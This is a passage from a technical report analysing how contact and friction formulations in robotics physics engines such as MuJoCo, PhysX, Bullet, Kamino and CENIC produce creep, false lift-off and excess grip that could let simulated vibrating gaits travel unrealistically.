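One way around this is to freeze the correction at a guessed sliding velocity $\sigma$, solve the resulting convex problem, update the guess, and repeat. If the process settles, the result satisfies the exact laws. If the solver stops early, the sliding condition becomes

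$$v_n^+ + \frac{d}{\Delta t} = \mu\left(\|v_t^+\| - \|\sigma_t\|\right).$$

Guessing too low a speed leaves some lift-off, while guessing too high a speed lets the foot sink into the floor. The speed is harder to guess well when the foot speeds up and stops at every time step, for the same reason that a warm start is harder. If a solver used the free velocity as its guess and never updated it, the shuffling block would sink by about 2 micrometres in a light step.

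In the cube tests by Le Lidec and colleagues, only the exact formulation closely matched the energy that sliding friction should dissipate. But "exact" refers to the equations for one time step. Beker and colleagues note that time-stepping still leaves contact events "blurred" across the step, which is why the block pushed with 20 N travels more than three times as far as it should on level ground, even under the exact laws.

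### Which engines use which formulation

Beker and colleagues match widely used engines to these formulations. They warn that every engine customizes its routine, so they list the nearest textbook method rather than the exact implementation.

| Engine | Contact formulation | Solver |
|---|---|---|
| ODE, DART | LCP with bounded friction components | projected Gauss-Seidel or pivoting |
| Bullet | LCP, or separate normal and friction problems | projected Gauss-Seidel or pivoting |
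| PhysX, Isaac | LCP | projected Gauss-Seidel or a variant called temporal Gauss-Seidel |
| MuJoCo and its GPU versions | regularized convex relaxation | Newton's method by default |
| Drake | regularized convex relaxation | Newton's method |
| Chrono | convex relaxation | projected Gauss-Seidel and other first-order methods |
| RaiSim | no lift-off, altered friction direction | contact by contact |
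| Siconos | exact | several, including Newton methods |
| Dojo | exact | interior-point method |
| Simple, Kamino | exact | convex problem with repeated correction |

The tutorial's table lists the exact cone formulation for RaiSim, but its text and the survey by Le Lidec and colleagues both describe the altered law, which is the entry used here.

The LCP row for PhysX and Isaac covers much of current robot learning, at least for robot hands. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, Abuelsamen (2026) finds that 54 of 113 methods train by reinforcement learning in a GPU simulator, most of them in Isaac Gym. The share may differ for walking robots.

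The table also narrows the possible causes in two of the reported cases. Wiley's quadruped ran in ODE, where separate friction limits could have given its feet at most 1.41 times the correct grip. That is far too little to explain the tenfold excess implied if the robots really covered a metre on the slipperiest floor. The policies that Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues trained for Bolt and Solo ran in Bullet, so the friction errors they suspected could have come from separate friction limits or early stopping, but probably not from lift-off. Distinguishing between the first two would require the number of solver iterations and the horizontal paths of the feet, neither of which the paper reports.

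## Soft contact, penalty forces and event-driven methods

MuJoCo and Drake make contact forces unique by adding regularization, which softens the contact. *Contact and Collision*, part of the manual for another simulator, ArtiSynth, explains that a softened contact no longer strictly prevents overlap. The effect is usually small in the normal direction, because the foot sinks a fraction of a millimetre and stops. Along the surface, the same softness can remove static friction altogether.

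### Why a soft contact creeps

In each tangential direction, and as long as friction stays below its limit, the equations that MuJoCo documents reduce to

$$R f = -b v - a,$$

where $f$ is the friction force, $v$ the sliding velocity, $a$ the tangential acceleration, $b$ a damping constant and $R$ the regularization. A foot at rest has $v = 0$ and $a = 0$, so $f$ must be zero too. A foot that carries a sideways load therefore cannot stand still. It speeds up until the damping term balances the load $F$, and then creeps at a steady speed of

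$$v = \frac{R F}{b}.$$

In the normal direction, MuJoCo's contact pushes back on a foot in proportion to how deep it has sunk. Friction has no corresponding term for how far the foot has slid, so no force pulls it back and the creep is permanent.

MuJoCo sets $R$ through a number called the impedance, $d$, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{1-d}{d}\,\frac{1}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the effective mass at the contact, the force needed there per unit of acceleration. The default impedance is 0.9 where the surfaces just touch and rises to 0.95 at a depth of 1 mm. The damping constant is $b = 2/(0.95\,T)$ for a critically damped contact with time constant $T$. According to Newton, MuJoCo's default $T$ is 0.02 s, so $b$ is about 105 per second.

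For a load of 2 m/s² times the effective mass, which is the pull of gravity on a slope of about 12 degrees, these defaults give

$$v = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times \frac{2}{105} = 2.1 \text{ mm/s}$$

at the surface, and 1.0 mm/s at a depth of 1 mm or more. A block that rests on one contact point under its own weight sinks about 0.37 mm. The impedance is then 0.914 and the creep speed 1.8 mm/s, or 11 cm per minute. A block on four contact points creeps more slowly, at about 0.5 mm/s, because each point carries only a quarter of the load.

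A robot's foot can creep faster than a block because a foot on a light leg has a small effective mass. If that mass is 0.2 kg and the foot presses down with 10 N, a sideways load of 2 N makes it creep at about 5 mm/s. That is faster than the real vibrating robot with spinning weights described earlier, which reached a little over 2 mm/s. A slow simulated glide could therefore come from creep alone, without any vibration.

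The time step does not appear in the formula for creep, so a shorter step does not reduce it. Creep does depend on the contact settings. Abuelsamen calls the depth of overlap "a property of the compliance someone chose, not of the engine", and the same is true of creep.

### Settings that reduce creep

The setting `impratio` divides the regularization in the friction directions only. Its default is 1, and a value of 10 would cut the creep in the first example from 2.1 to 0.2 mm/s. The MuJoCo documentation recommends suppressing slip with a large `impratio`, elliptic friction cones and the Newton solver at a very small tolerance. MuJoCo uses pyramidal cones by default, and according to the documentation these give slightly different soft contacts from elliptic ones. The calculations here assume elliptic cones.

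If slip remains a problem, the user can switch on the NoSlip pass. After the main solver finishes, this pass solves for the friction forces again with $R = 0$, so a contact at rest can carry a sideways load without moving. According to the MuJoCo documentation, the combined result no longer solves a single well-defined problem and can occasionally become unstable when many contacts interact. The pass also processes contacts one at a time, so it can bring back the dependence on contact order described in the previous section.

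Anyone who wants to reproduce a suspicious gait from MuJoCo therefore needs these settings as well as the time step.

### Whether vibration turns creep into travel

The answers in this subsection follow from the equations above. They are predictions for a single contact and do not describe any reported gait.

When impedance is constant, creep is proportional to force. A vibrating push whose force averages zero therefore causes no net creep, however fast or uneven the push is.

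But the impedance rises as the foot sinks, so a heavily loaded foot creeps less than a lightly loaded one. Suppose the load on the 1 kg shuffling block alternates between 2 and 18 N as before, but slowly. Once the block has settled, the impedance is about 0.901 in the light phase and 0.929 in the heavy phase. If the block is pushed forwards with 0.8 N while light and backwards with 0.8 N while heavy, it creeps forwards at 0.84 mm/s and backwards at 0.58 mm/s, for an average forward drift of 0.13 mm/s. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, both pushes are below the friction limit, so a real block would not move.

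This drift nearly disappears at the step rate. While friction stays below its limit, the equations give

$$a = -d\,b\,v + (1-d)\,\frac{F}{m},$$

so creep takes about $1/(db) \approx 10$ ms to build up or die away. A push that reverses at every 2 ms step reaches only a tenth of the steady creep speed before it reverses. One that reverses every 20 ms reaches almost 80% of it. The depth has even less time to change, and moves by only about 1.5 micrometres from one step to the next. As a result, the drift falls to roughly half a micrometre per second. It even changes direction, because the block is deepest at the start of the light step. An optimizer would gain almost nothing from it.

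Changes in posture do not help either. MuJoCo normally estimates the effective mass once, in the model's initial pose, so $R$ does not vary as a leg bends and stretches. $R$ would vary if the user turned on MuJoCo's optional exact calculation.

A more serious error appears when the push exceeds the friction limit in the light phase. The foot then slides, and the soft contact is slow to stop it. Solving the equations for the friction force gives

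$$f = -d\,(F + m b v),$$

which cancels most of the applied push but reduces the sliding speed only over about 10 ms. A real 1 kg block sliding at 4 mm/s against 9 N of friction stops in less than half a millisecond.

If the load on the same block switches every 2 ms and the push is raised to 2 N, the block advances at 0.55 mm/s in exact motion. A time-stepping method with a 2 ms step and exact contact laws gives 1.0 mm/s, and MuJoCo's equations with default contact settings give about 3.1 mm/s.

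The cause becomes clear from the average friction force, which must be zero in steady motion on level ground. In the light phase, friction drags the block back with about 1.5 N, more than the 1 N that the 2 N load allows, because lift-off raises the contact force. In the heavy phase, friction must push the block forwards just as hard. With a real block, static friction supplies this force by resisting the backward push while the block stands still. The soft contact supplies it while the block slides forwards at a few millimetres per second, so the floor pushes the block in the direction it is already sliding. Real friction with a stationary floor cannot do this. MuJoCo acknowledges that in models of this type friction "may not be maximally dissipative", but considers the effects numerically small. They probably are for a walking robot, but they can account for most of the travel in a gait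 that covers a few micrometres per cycle.

The remedies for creep do not remove this error. With $R = 0$ in the friction directions, the block's speed rises to about 4 mm/s, because damping stops a slide as slowly as before. A shorter time step does not help either. If the load still switches every 2 ms, the speed with the default settings approaches 3.8 mm/s as the step shrinks. A shorter contact time constant $T$ does help, because it makes the contact stiffer. With a push of 5 N, the block would leave the floor in some steps, and a calculation this simple would no longer apply.

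### Friction that depends on sliding speed

Penalty methods need a friction force that they can compute directly from the current motion. Many of them smooth Coulomb's law so that the force grows with sliding speed and levels off at the limit. Kurtz and Castro (2025), in *CENIC*, give one such formula:

$$f = -\mu N \frac{v}{\sqrt{v^2 + v_s^2}}.$$

The threshold speed $v_s$ sets how sharply friction rises. There is no true sticking, because zero speed means zero friction. A foot whose load is a fraction $\phi$ of the friction limit creeps at

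$$v = v_s \frac{\phi}{\sqrt{1-\phi^2}}.$$

At half the limit, this is 0.58 times the threshold speed, compared with exactly 0.5 times for a straight-line ramp. The table applies the formula to the default thresholds that Kurtz and Castro list. The results are only approximate for the other programs, which have their own smoothing curves.

| Simulator | Threshold speed | Creep at half the limit | Creep at 90% of the limit |
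|---|---|---|---|
| CENIC | 0.1 mm/s | 0.06 mm/s | 0.2 mm/s |
| Simbody | 10 mm/s | 5.8 mm/s | 21 mm/s |
| Hyfydy, MSC Adams | 100 mm/s | 58 mm/s | 206 mm/s |

Simbody and Hyfydy are biomechanics simulators, and Adams is an engineering tool. In these fields, a few centimetres per second of sliding may be negligible next to the speed of a running leg, but it would be a serious error for a robot that is supposed to stand on a slope.

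A small threshold has a cost. 20-sim, a modelling program, explains in its documentation that a slope steep enough to avoid creep produces a stiff model, which is hard to simulate. As with the velocity servo in the first section, friction computed from the velocity at the start of the step can overshoot and reverse the motion. Below the threshold, the formula acts like a damper of strength $\mu N/v_s$, and the velocity keeps alternating without dying out if

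$$v_s < \frac{\mu N \Delta t}{2m}.$$

For a 1 kg block with $\mu = 0.5$, a 10 N load and a 2 ms step, the friction formula itself shakes the block at the step rate if the velocity threshold is below 5 mm/s. A threshold of 0.1 mm/s would require steps shorter than 0.04 ms. The simulator can avoid the shaking by computing friction from the velocity at the end of the step, as CENIC does. Otherwise, a threshold high enough to prevent the shaking lets a foot creep.

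Smoothed friction can also turn back-and-forth creep into net travel. At speeds well below the threshold, the force is proportional to both load and sliding velocity. Cicconofri and colleagues used the same law for bristle robots, so smoothed friction rectifies vibration in the same way. With the alternating load and the 0.8 N push from the MuJoCo example, the block creeps forwards at 1.33 times the threshold speed and backwards at 0.09 times. If each phase lasts long enough for the speed to settle, the block should stay still but instead drifts forwards at an average of 0.62 times the threshold speed, or about 6 mm/s for a threshold of 10 mm/s.

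In the light phase the block needs more than 10 ms to reach that speed. When the push reverses every 2 ms, the block's velocity lags about a quarter of a cycle behind the load, and the drift almost vanishes. Raising the push to 2 N gives a drift of about 0.25 mm/s, less than half the correct 0.55 mm/s. Smoothing therefore weakens this gait at the step rate, where MuJoCo's soft contact exaggerates it, and creates a false gait at lower frequencies. The two methods differ because smoothed friction responds only to velocity, while MuJoCo's solver also uses the applied force.

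Some friction models keep a memory of small displacements. The LuGre model, which 20-sim also offers, represents the surface as elastic bristles whose average deflection produces friction. At low speeds the standard form of the model gives the deflection $z$ as

$$\dot z = v - |v|\,\frac{z}{z_{\max}},$$

where $z_{\max}$ is the deflection at which the bristles slip. A constant load below the limit bends the bristles and then holds still, so a foot at rest does not creep. Vibration changes this. If the load holds $z$ near $\phi\,z_{\max}$, the deflection can repeat from cycle to cycle only if the average velocity is $\phi$ times the average of $|v|$. A foot at half the limit that vibrates with an average speed of 1 mm/s thus drifts at 0.5 mm/s in the direction of the load. On a slope that is downhill, so the drift would normally work against a climbing robot.

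VoxCAD avoided creep without smoothing or bristles, through the static-friction flags described earlier.

### Solvers that correct positions

Position-based solvers are common in computer graphics, as Beker and colleagues note. They first move each body as if there were no contacts, then shift the bodies until they no longer overlap, and finally compute the velocities from the change in position. Friction is also applied as a shift, which cancels the step's sideways displacement up to $\mu$ times the normal correction.

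In a 2 ms step, gravity displaces the resting 1 kg block of the first section downward by 39 micrometres. Friction can then cancel up to 20 micrometres of sideways displacement. A 4 N push displaces the block by 16 micrometres, and the solver removes all of it, so the block sticks without creeping. A sliding step gives the same result as the exact contact laws at that time step. With a converged position-based solver, the block under the alternating load and the 2 N push would therefore also advance at 1.0 mm/s.

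Creep returns when the solver stops early. Suppose its sweeps leave a fraction $\rho$ of the sideways displacement uncorrected. The leftover displacement becomes velocity, which adds to the displacement in the next step, until the block creeps at

$$v = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\frac{F\,\Delta t}{m}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, a 2 N load and a 2 ms step, that is 0.44 mm/s. Unlike creep in MuJoCo, it shrinks with the time step as well as with the number of sweeps.

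The link between friction and the normal correction matters more for a vibrating foot. A 1 kg block that starts the step 0.1 mm inside the floor needs a normal correction of 139 micrometres instead of 39, so friction can cancel up to 70 micrometres instead of 20. For that one step, the block has about 3.5 times its usual grip. A controller could exploit this by making the foot land hard just before each backward push. Impulse-based solvers have the same weakness if they remove the whole overlap in one step. Engines often try to remove the upward speed that such a correction leaves behind. Rapier, for example, ends with solver iterations that omit the correction forces, but this does not necessarily remove the extra friction.

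### Locating every contact change

An event-driven method would find the moment in the heavy phase when the shuffling block stops, and restart the integration there. That would remove the error described earlier, so the block would correctly slide down the 10-degree slope under a 20 N push instead of climbing it.

Each time a foot lands, lifts, sticks or starts to slide, an event-driven method must find the exact time of the event and solve the contact problem again. A foot that slides and sticks once per 4 ms cycle, with two changes of load, produces about 750 events per second. Four such feet produce 3000, which is feasible but takes much more computation than the 500 solutions per second of a 2 ms time-stepping method that handles all feet together.

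Bouncing is worse because a foot can land infinitely many times in a few milliseconds. If it lands at 10 mm/s and always rebounds at half its landing speed, the first bounce lasts about 1 ms, each later bounce lasts half as long as the one before, and the twentieth lasts about 2 ns. The foot comes to rest after about 2 ms, but a simulator that has to locate every landing never reaches that time.

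In practice, a program has to declare the foot to be at rest at some threshold. With a threshold of 1 microsecond, each landing takes about ten events. A slowly walking robot lands only a few times per second, but a foot that vibrates at 250 Hz and bounces on every landing generates about 2500 events per second. The threshold is also a new numerical setting that an optimizer might exploit, although the errors it allows are much smaller than those of a 2 ms step.

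Event location corrects only the timing. A controller trained this way could still rely on a friction coefficient that is too high, or on motors that respond faster than real ones. The equations for rigid bodies with Coulomb friction can also have no solution in continuous time. This is known as Painlevé's paradox, and finding the event times does not resolve it.

### Letting the error set the step

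Error-controlled integration also shortens the step when something fast happens, without needing to identify the event. The integrator computes each step in two ways, takes the difference as an estimate of the error, and retries with a shorter step if the estimate exceeds a tolerance. Engineering software has long used this method, but Kurtz and Castro explain that robotics has mostly avoided it because stiff contacts and sharply rising friction make even advanced integrators take tiny steps and sometimes stall.

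Kurtz and Castro's integrator, CENIC, estimates its error by comparing one full step with two half steps. Each step is a convex problem, so the solver converges at any step length, and the integrator shortens steps only for accuracy. CENIC calculates friction using the normal force from the start of the step, the same lag that, as described in the previous section, can reverse a vibrating gait when the load changes at every step. In CENIC the lag shrinks with the step, and the error estimate is meant to keep the lag's effect within the tolerance. The lag also removes lift-off, which according to Kurtz and Castro persists in MuJoCo even as the time step goes to zero.

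In the main test against real hardware, a robot dropped thin objects into a bin and emptied the bin onto a wire dish rack. Kurtz and Castro replayed the recorded commands in simulation and looked for objects that rattled or passed through each other. With fixed steps, the visible errors disappeared only at a step size of 1 ms, and the simulation then ran at 21% of real-time speed. With error control, they disappeared at a tolerance of $10^{-3}$, at 342% of real-time speed. In a harder test, 20 spheres and cubes fell into a box. Of the five error-controlled integrators compared, only CENIC ran faster than real time.

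A speed comparison with fixed-step engines included a simulation of a quadruped, Boston Dynamics' Spot, falling to the ground with its motors off. CENIC ran at speeds comparable to those of MuJoCo, Isaac Sim, Genesis and Drake. In MuJoCo, with a 1 ms step and default settings, Spot sank up to 3.1 cm into the ground, compared with 6.4 mm in CENIC's fixed-step mode. The test used a single scene, but reinforcement learning usually requires many scenes at once, which engines for graphics processors are built to run. The results are therefore little guide to how much computation training a policy with CENIC would take.

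In the experiment closest to a vibrating gait, a 1 kg box sat on an oscillating conveyor belt. The coefficient of friction was 1.0 while the box stuck and 0.5 while it slid. At a tolerance of $10^{-5}$, the simulated box caught on the belt at low speeds, but the sudden change from sliding to sticking appeared only at a tolerance of $10^{-8}$.

That is far stricter than the $10^{-3}$ that Kurtz and Castro recommend for interactive work. They describe the tolerance as roughly a length scale, so $10^{-3}$ corresponds to about 1 mm if positions are in metres. In the light phase of the original shuffling block, one 2 ms step and two 1 ms steps end only 4 micrometres apart. An integrator with a 1 mm tolerance would accept the longer step, even though the block then travels over 50% farther than it should. This small error in each cycle adds up over 250 cycles per second.

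Kurtz and Castro also measure the error in positions only, because velocities jump at every impact and checking their error would force very short steps. This made CENIC more than ten times faster in scenes with many contacts. But whether a foot sticks or slides depends on its velocity, and positions alone can mislead. In one of their tests, a conventional Runge-Kutta integrator computed noisy, unstable contact forces for a peg held in a gripper, yet the positions looked right until the gripper dropped the peg.

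To resolve a gait that moves by micrometres, the tolerance would have to be about a micrometre or less. Tightening the tolerance from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$ raised the computing time for ten simulated seconds of the falling spheres and cubes from 0.65 to 2.7 seconds, and Kurtz and Castro note that their first-order method becomes less efficient at tight tolerances. Their treatment of controllers helps with stiff joint servos, which CENIC can simulate without extra steps, but it assumes that forces vary smoothly with the robot's state. A policy that switches its command every 2 ms violates that assumption. The integrator would have to end a step at each switch or detect the switch through the error estimate, and it might miss the switch if the tolerance is loose.

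## Controlled comparisons of physics engines

The errors calculated so far are for single blocks and idealized solvers. A real engine combines several approximations and adds its own default settings, so its errors can be larger or smaller. Researchers measure them by running the same scene in several engines and comparing the results with a known answer or with recordings of real objects.

*Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics* (Erez, Tassa and Todorov, 2015) compared Bullet, Havok, MuJoCo, ODE and PhysX, using the same models in each. It tested self-consistency, which is how closely an engine's results at an ordinary time step match its own results at a much smaller one. MuJoCo, which the same three researchers had designed for robotics, did best on the robotics tests. The ranking is now mostly of historical interest. Self-consistency doesn't detect errors that stay the same as the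 step shrinks, such as the creep of a soft contact or the uneven grip of a friction pyramid.

Physics engines differ in collision detection, integrator and default settings as well as in how they solve contact. Le Lidec and colleagues therefore rewrote the main contact models in a single program with shared collision detection and dynamics. Unless they state otherwise, they used a 1 ms time step and allowed up to 10,000 solver iterations. Sharing this code isolates the contact model, but a rewritten solver with a generous iteration limit can perform better than the original engine.

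Different training platforms can also share a physics backend, in which case they are likely to share its contact errors. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which describes a new GPU engine, notes that training platforms typically build on existing backends, such as PhysX or a GPU version of MuJoCo.

### False slip under load

*Kamino* (Tsounis, Maloisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of false slip. The engine, also called Kamino, solves the exact contact laws on a graphics processor. It runs inside Newton, which also offers MuJoCo Warp (a GPU version of MuJoCo) and a position-based solver called XPBD, so all three could simulate the same scene. A horizontal force pushed a box on a plane, rising steadily from zero to 1.5 times the friction limit. The force then stopped and the box slid to a halt. The reference motion came from integrating the exact contact forces in steps of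 0.1 ms.

Kamino closely matched the reference. XPBD also came close after the researchers raised its iterations from the default 2 to 20, but its box began to slide very slowly before the force reached the friction limit. With MuJoCo Warp's default settings, the box stuck too much. Softer settings gave the correct total distance, but the path was still wrong and the box sank noticeably into the ground.

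The excessive sticking and the creep calculated for MuJoCo in the previous section can both occur, because the creep would hardly show in a plot of the box's position. Assuming a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a force that rises for one second, the box would reach about 0.4 m/s, while creep just below the friction limit would be about 5 mm/s at most with MuJoCo's defaults. However, 5 mm/s is faster than the 2.6 mm/s at which the shuffling block should travel.

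Tsounis and colleagues attribute XPBD's early slip to its formulation, but a position-based solver that converges can hold a pushed block still, as calculated earlier. The slip could instead come from error left over after 20 iterations, which would look the same.

Le Lidec and colleagues pushed a standing Solo-12 quadruped sideways while varying the softness of its contacts. Making them soft along the floor removed dry friction, and the contacts oscillated sideways instead of staying still. Soft contacts can therefore let feet vibrate even when a robot is only standing, though the researchers did not study this oscillation as a gait.

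### False separation while sliding

MuJoCo Warp's box also wobbled as it slid, as if the ground were uneven. Tsounis and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a correction term that exact formulations use to prevent lift-off. The wobble changes the load on the contact points, but it could help a vibrating gait only if it were synchronized with the gait's stroke. This test cannot show whether that would happen, because the box was pulled by a smooth force.

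Jin (2024), in *Complementarity-Free Multi-Contact Modeling and Optimization for Dexterous Manipulation*, compared contact models in a scene that makes lift-off easy to see. A 0.2 kg sphere with a 50 mm radius lay on one plane, with a second plane 2 mm above the sphere. A constant 1 N force pushed it sideways. The friction coefficient was 0.3 and the time step was 10 ms. The sphere should touch only the lower plane and keep accelerating, as it did under the exact laws and under an LCP with separate friction limits. Under two versions of the convex relaxation, it stopped accelerating.

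The lift-off formula gives the speed at which this should happen. The relaxation requires a gap of at least $\mu v \Delta t$ on each side of the sphere, and the two gaps must fit into 2 mm:

$$v \le \frac{0.002}{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.01} = 0.33 \text{ m/s}.$$

A real sphere would pass this speed after about 0.16 s. With a 1 ms step, the false speed limit would be ten times higher. Lift-off slows the sphere here, so lift-off does not always help a moving body. A foot on an open floor would only hover, because it has no plane above it.

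Jin also slid a 10 g cube along the ground at an initial 2 m/s, with a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a 2 ms step. Under a basic convex relaxation, the cube moved up and down as it slid. Jin's own model, which treats contact as a spring and damper, reduced this motion considerably. But when Jin dropped a spinning cube, doubling the model's contact stiffness made the contact oscillate more.

These tests use speeds far above those of a vibrating foot. In the dragged-cube test described earlier, the cube reaches about 6.5 m/s under Coulomb's law. Le Lidec and colleagues acknowledge that such speeds are high for robotics and chose them for illustration. At that speed and a 1 ms step, the false gap is 2.6 mm, compared with a few micrometres under the shuffling block. But the block's gap is not small relative to its motion. With $\mu = 0.4$, a foot that reverses at every step would hover at a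 height of 40% of its stroke.

### Dependence on direction

Only one of these comparisons, the test by Le Lidec and colleagues in which a cube drifted sideways under a friction pyramid, shows that friction can depend on the direction of sliding. The box in Newton and the sphere between two planes were each pushed in a single direction, so neither test compares directions. A pyramid would show no error if its friction axes lined up with the push, which could be why the LCP did as well as the exact laws in Jin's test.

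The calculations earlier in the report therefore remain the main evidence for a foot that moves in a triangle or circle over the floor. Repeating the box experiment at several angles to the engine's axes would be a simple test.

### Dependence on iterations

Iterations matter most when a light body carries a heavy one. Tsounis and colleagues dropped one box onto another, using two 1 kg boxes in one run and a 1 kg and a 100 kg box in the others. Kamino gave the correct motion every time. XPBD's result depended on the masses and was best with the heavy box at the bottom. More iterations reduced XPBD's error, but it was still significant at 200 iterations, a hundred times the default. A legged robot resembles the case with the heavy box on top, since its feet usually weigh much less than the body above them.

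They also tested three robots, the bipeds BDX and DR Legs and the humanoid Olaf. Random joint torques made each one fall to the ground. Every solver then computed single steps from the same states, taken from a Kamino run at 10,000 steps per second. The table gives a combined error that is zero only if the computed forces satisfy both contact laws. The first number in each cell is the median error, and the second is the 90th percentile.

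| Robot | Kamino | MuJoCo Warp | XPBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDX | 0.0003 / 0.12 | 0.072 / 0.26 | 0.022 / 0.17 |
| Olaf | 0.00008 / 0.0004 | 0.041 / 0.091 | 0.028 / 0.033 |
| DR Legs | 0.0007 / 0.44 | 0.0065 / 0.44 | 0.0086 / 0.34 |

The measure favours Kamino because it is based on the exact laws that Kamino is designed to solve. MuJoCo Warp solves an altered law, so it would show an error even if it converged perfectly. The people who ran the comparison also built Kamino.

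For vibrating feet, the second numbers are more relevant than the medians. On BDX, Kamino's median error is about 240 times smaller than MuJoCo Warp's, but its second number is only about 2 times smaller. On DR Legs the difference disappears. Tsounis and colleagues chose these two statistics to filter out steps in which a fast impact drove a body into the ground, because these caused large errors in every solver. A walking robot produces few such steps, but a foot that lands once per 4 ms cycle would land in every other 2 ms step, although at a much lower speed.

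### Dependence on step size

Le Lidec and colleagues repeated the dragged-cube test at different time steps, comparing each solver with its own result at 0.01 ms. The convex relaxation was the most sensitive to step size, because the cube lifted off. Under the exact laws and RaiSim's model, the cube's energy changed only slightly with it.

Step size can still matter with an exact solver. The researchers chose this scene because the cube's contact points stay the same and the force on it grows smoothly. The dragged cube never starts and stops within a few steps, so the test cannot detect the timing error that makes the shuffling block travel too far.

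Tsounis and colleagues also report how much accuracy slows simulation. For BDX, MuJoCo Warp computed 6.1 million steps per second across all parallel simulations, XPBD 580,000 and Kamino 240,000. In the same computing time, MuJoCo Warp could therefore use a time step about 25 times shorter than Kamino's. That would shrink lift-off by the same factor, but it would not reduce creep.

### Landings and overlaps

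When a vibrating foot leaves the floor, its motion also depends on how the engine handles landings. Tsounis and colleagues dropped a ball that should rebound at 80% of its landing speed. In Kamino and XPBD, the ball closely followed the correct path. MuJoCo Warp has no setting for such a rebound, so the researchers approximated it by reducing the damping of the engine's soft contact. The result was close to the correct path, but the ball sank visibly into the floor.

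Zhou and colleagues compared how PhysX and MuJoCo push overlapping bodies apart, the mechanism suspected in the vibrating soft robots. They placed a can in a basket at 300 resting poses, using the same shapes, masses and 4 ms time step in both engines. Under MuJoCo's default contact, the can left at 0.24 m/s when it overlapped the basket by 10 mm and at 1.05 m/s when it overlapped by 20 mm. Removing the whole overlap in one step would require speeds of 2.5 and 5 m/s, so MuJoCo's soft contact makes the can leave much more slowly.

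In PhysX, a heavier can or more solver iterations did not stop the violent ejections, but limiting the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies helped. With that limit set to 1 or 0.1 m/s, or with MuJoCo's default contact, exit speeds stayed between 0.14 and 1.5 m/s at every depth tested. If a gait in PhysX is suspected of exploiting overlap corrections, it is therefore better to try changing this limit before the iteration count. The overlaps in the test were hundreds of times deeper than the hopping block's, which were about 30 micrometres, so the exit speeds do not apply directly to the block.

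Shortening the contact time constant, a remedy from the previous section, reduces MuJoCo's false push on a sliding foot, but MuJoCo rejects any value below two time steps, which is 4 ms for a 2 ms step. When Zhou and colleagues turned this check off in the same test and used shorter constants, the simulation diverged.

### Recorded impacts of real objects

Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021), in *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, compared engines with real impacts instead of a formula. They recorded 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table and, for each engine, searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced them. The simulations ran at 1480 steps per second, and smaller steps did not improve the match. A tilt test of the real cube gave a friction coefficient of 0.18.

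| Engine | Best-fitting friction | Average position error | Average rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5 mm | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1 mm | 21.7° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9 mm | 16.5° |

Drake used spring-and-damper contact with smoothed friction at the time, so its row says little about the convex relaxation it uses now.

Bullet matched the impacts closely only with a friction coefficient twice the measured value. A friction pyramid cannot explain this, because its extra grip along the diagonals would call for a lower coefficient. The higher value probably compensates for some other error in the simulated impact. Using it to simulate a crawling robot would give the robot too much grip. The fitted coefficient of 0.36 allows a gait to climb slopes of up to 19.8 degrees, while the measured 0.18 allows only 10.2. An engine that matches impacts well may therefore still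 get the friction under a vibrating foot wrong.

The recordings also contain only 148 positions per second, too few to resolve oscillations above 74 Hz. The fitted contacts are soft as well. At Drake's fitted stiffness, and ignoring damping, the cube on a single contact point would take about 18 ms to sink in and spring back, which is more than four cycles of a 250 Hz vibration.

Acosta and colleagues repeated the exercise with 22 jumps by the biped Cassie, looking at the 50 ms around each landing. Drake and MuJoCo both reproduced the main motion well. A wide range of contact settings fitted the landings almost equally well, so these data do little to identify the correct ones.

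This test excluded Bullet because Bullet had no built-in way to model reflected inertia, the extra resistance that a motor and its gears add when a joint changes speed. Without reflected inertia, rapid reversals take less torque than they should. Bolt and Solo learned their short, rapid steps in Bullet, and Ordonez-Apraez and colleagues named missing motor dynamics as one cause. Some of what looks like a contact exploit could therefore come from joints that reverse too easily.

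### Walking robots with the same controller

Two of the comparisons ran the same robot controller under several solvers. Le Lidec and colleagues used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead, to make the Solo-12 robot walk at a target speed. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the contact model hardly affected the robot's speed. The feet mostly stuck to the ground, and all the models treat sticking similarly.

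On bumpy ground with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the robot's speed under RaiSim's model and under the convex relaxation soon differed significantly from its speed under the exact contact and friction laws. Even the solver for the exact laws sometimes failed to converge within the iteration limit. These results are especially relevant to shuffling gaits, which slide in every cycle. An engine that looks reliable for ordinary walking may not be reliable for shuffling.

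Tsounis and colleagues had DR Legs, a robot whose legs contain closed loops of rods, follow a prerecorded walk. Kamino produced a stable walk with a 1.25 ms step, while XPBD needed a 0.2 ms step and the walk played at half speed. In MuJoCo Warp, which needs one body as the root of the mechanism, the same commands made the robot walk when the root was the pelvis and fall when it was the left foot. A difference between engines can therefore come from the joints rather than from contact with the floor.

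### Measured errors by formulation

The table lists the main measurements. "Calculated" marks a size that follows from the scene's settings and was not reported by the researchers.

| Formulation | Scene | Error | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-sided pyramid (Le Lidec and colleagues) | sliding cube | sideways drift | visible in the path |
| Convex relaxation (Le Lidec and colleagues) | dragged cube | false height | proportional to the step; 2.6 mm at 1 ms and 6.5 m/s (calculated) |
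| Convex relaxation (Jin) | sphere between planes, 10 ms step | false speed limit | 0.33 m/s (calculated) |
| Regularized convex relaxation, MuJoCo Warp (Tsounis and colleagues) | pushed box; falling robots | excess sticking, wobble; contact-law error | median error 0.0065 to 0.072 |
| Position-based, XPBD (Tsounis and colleagues) | pushed box; falling robots | early slip; contact-law error | very slow slip; median error 0.0086 to 0.028 |
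| Exact laws, Kamino (Tsounis and colleagues) | pushed box; falling robots | contact-law error | median below 0.001, but up to 0.44 at the 90th percentile |
| Regularized convex relaxation, MuJoCo (Zhou and colleagues) | can overlapping a basket, 4 ms step | false exit speed | 0.24 m/s from 10 mm |
| LCP, Bullet (Acosta and colleagues) | tossed cube | best-fitting friction too high | 0.36 instead of 0.18 |
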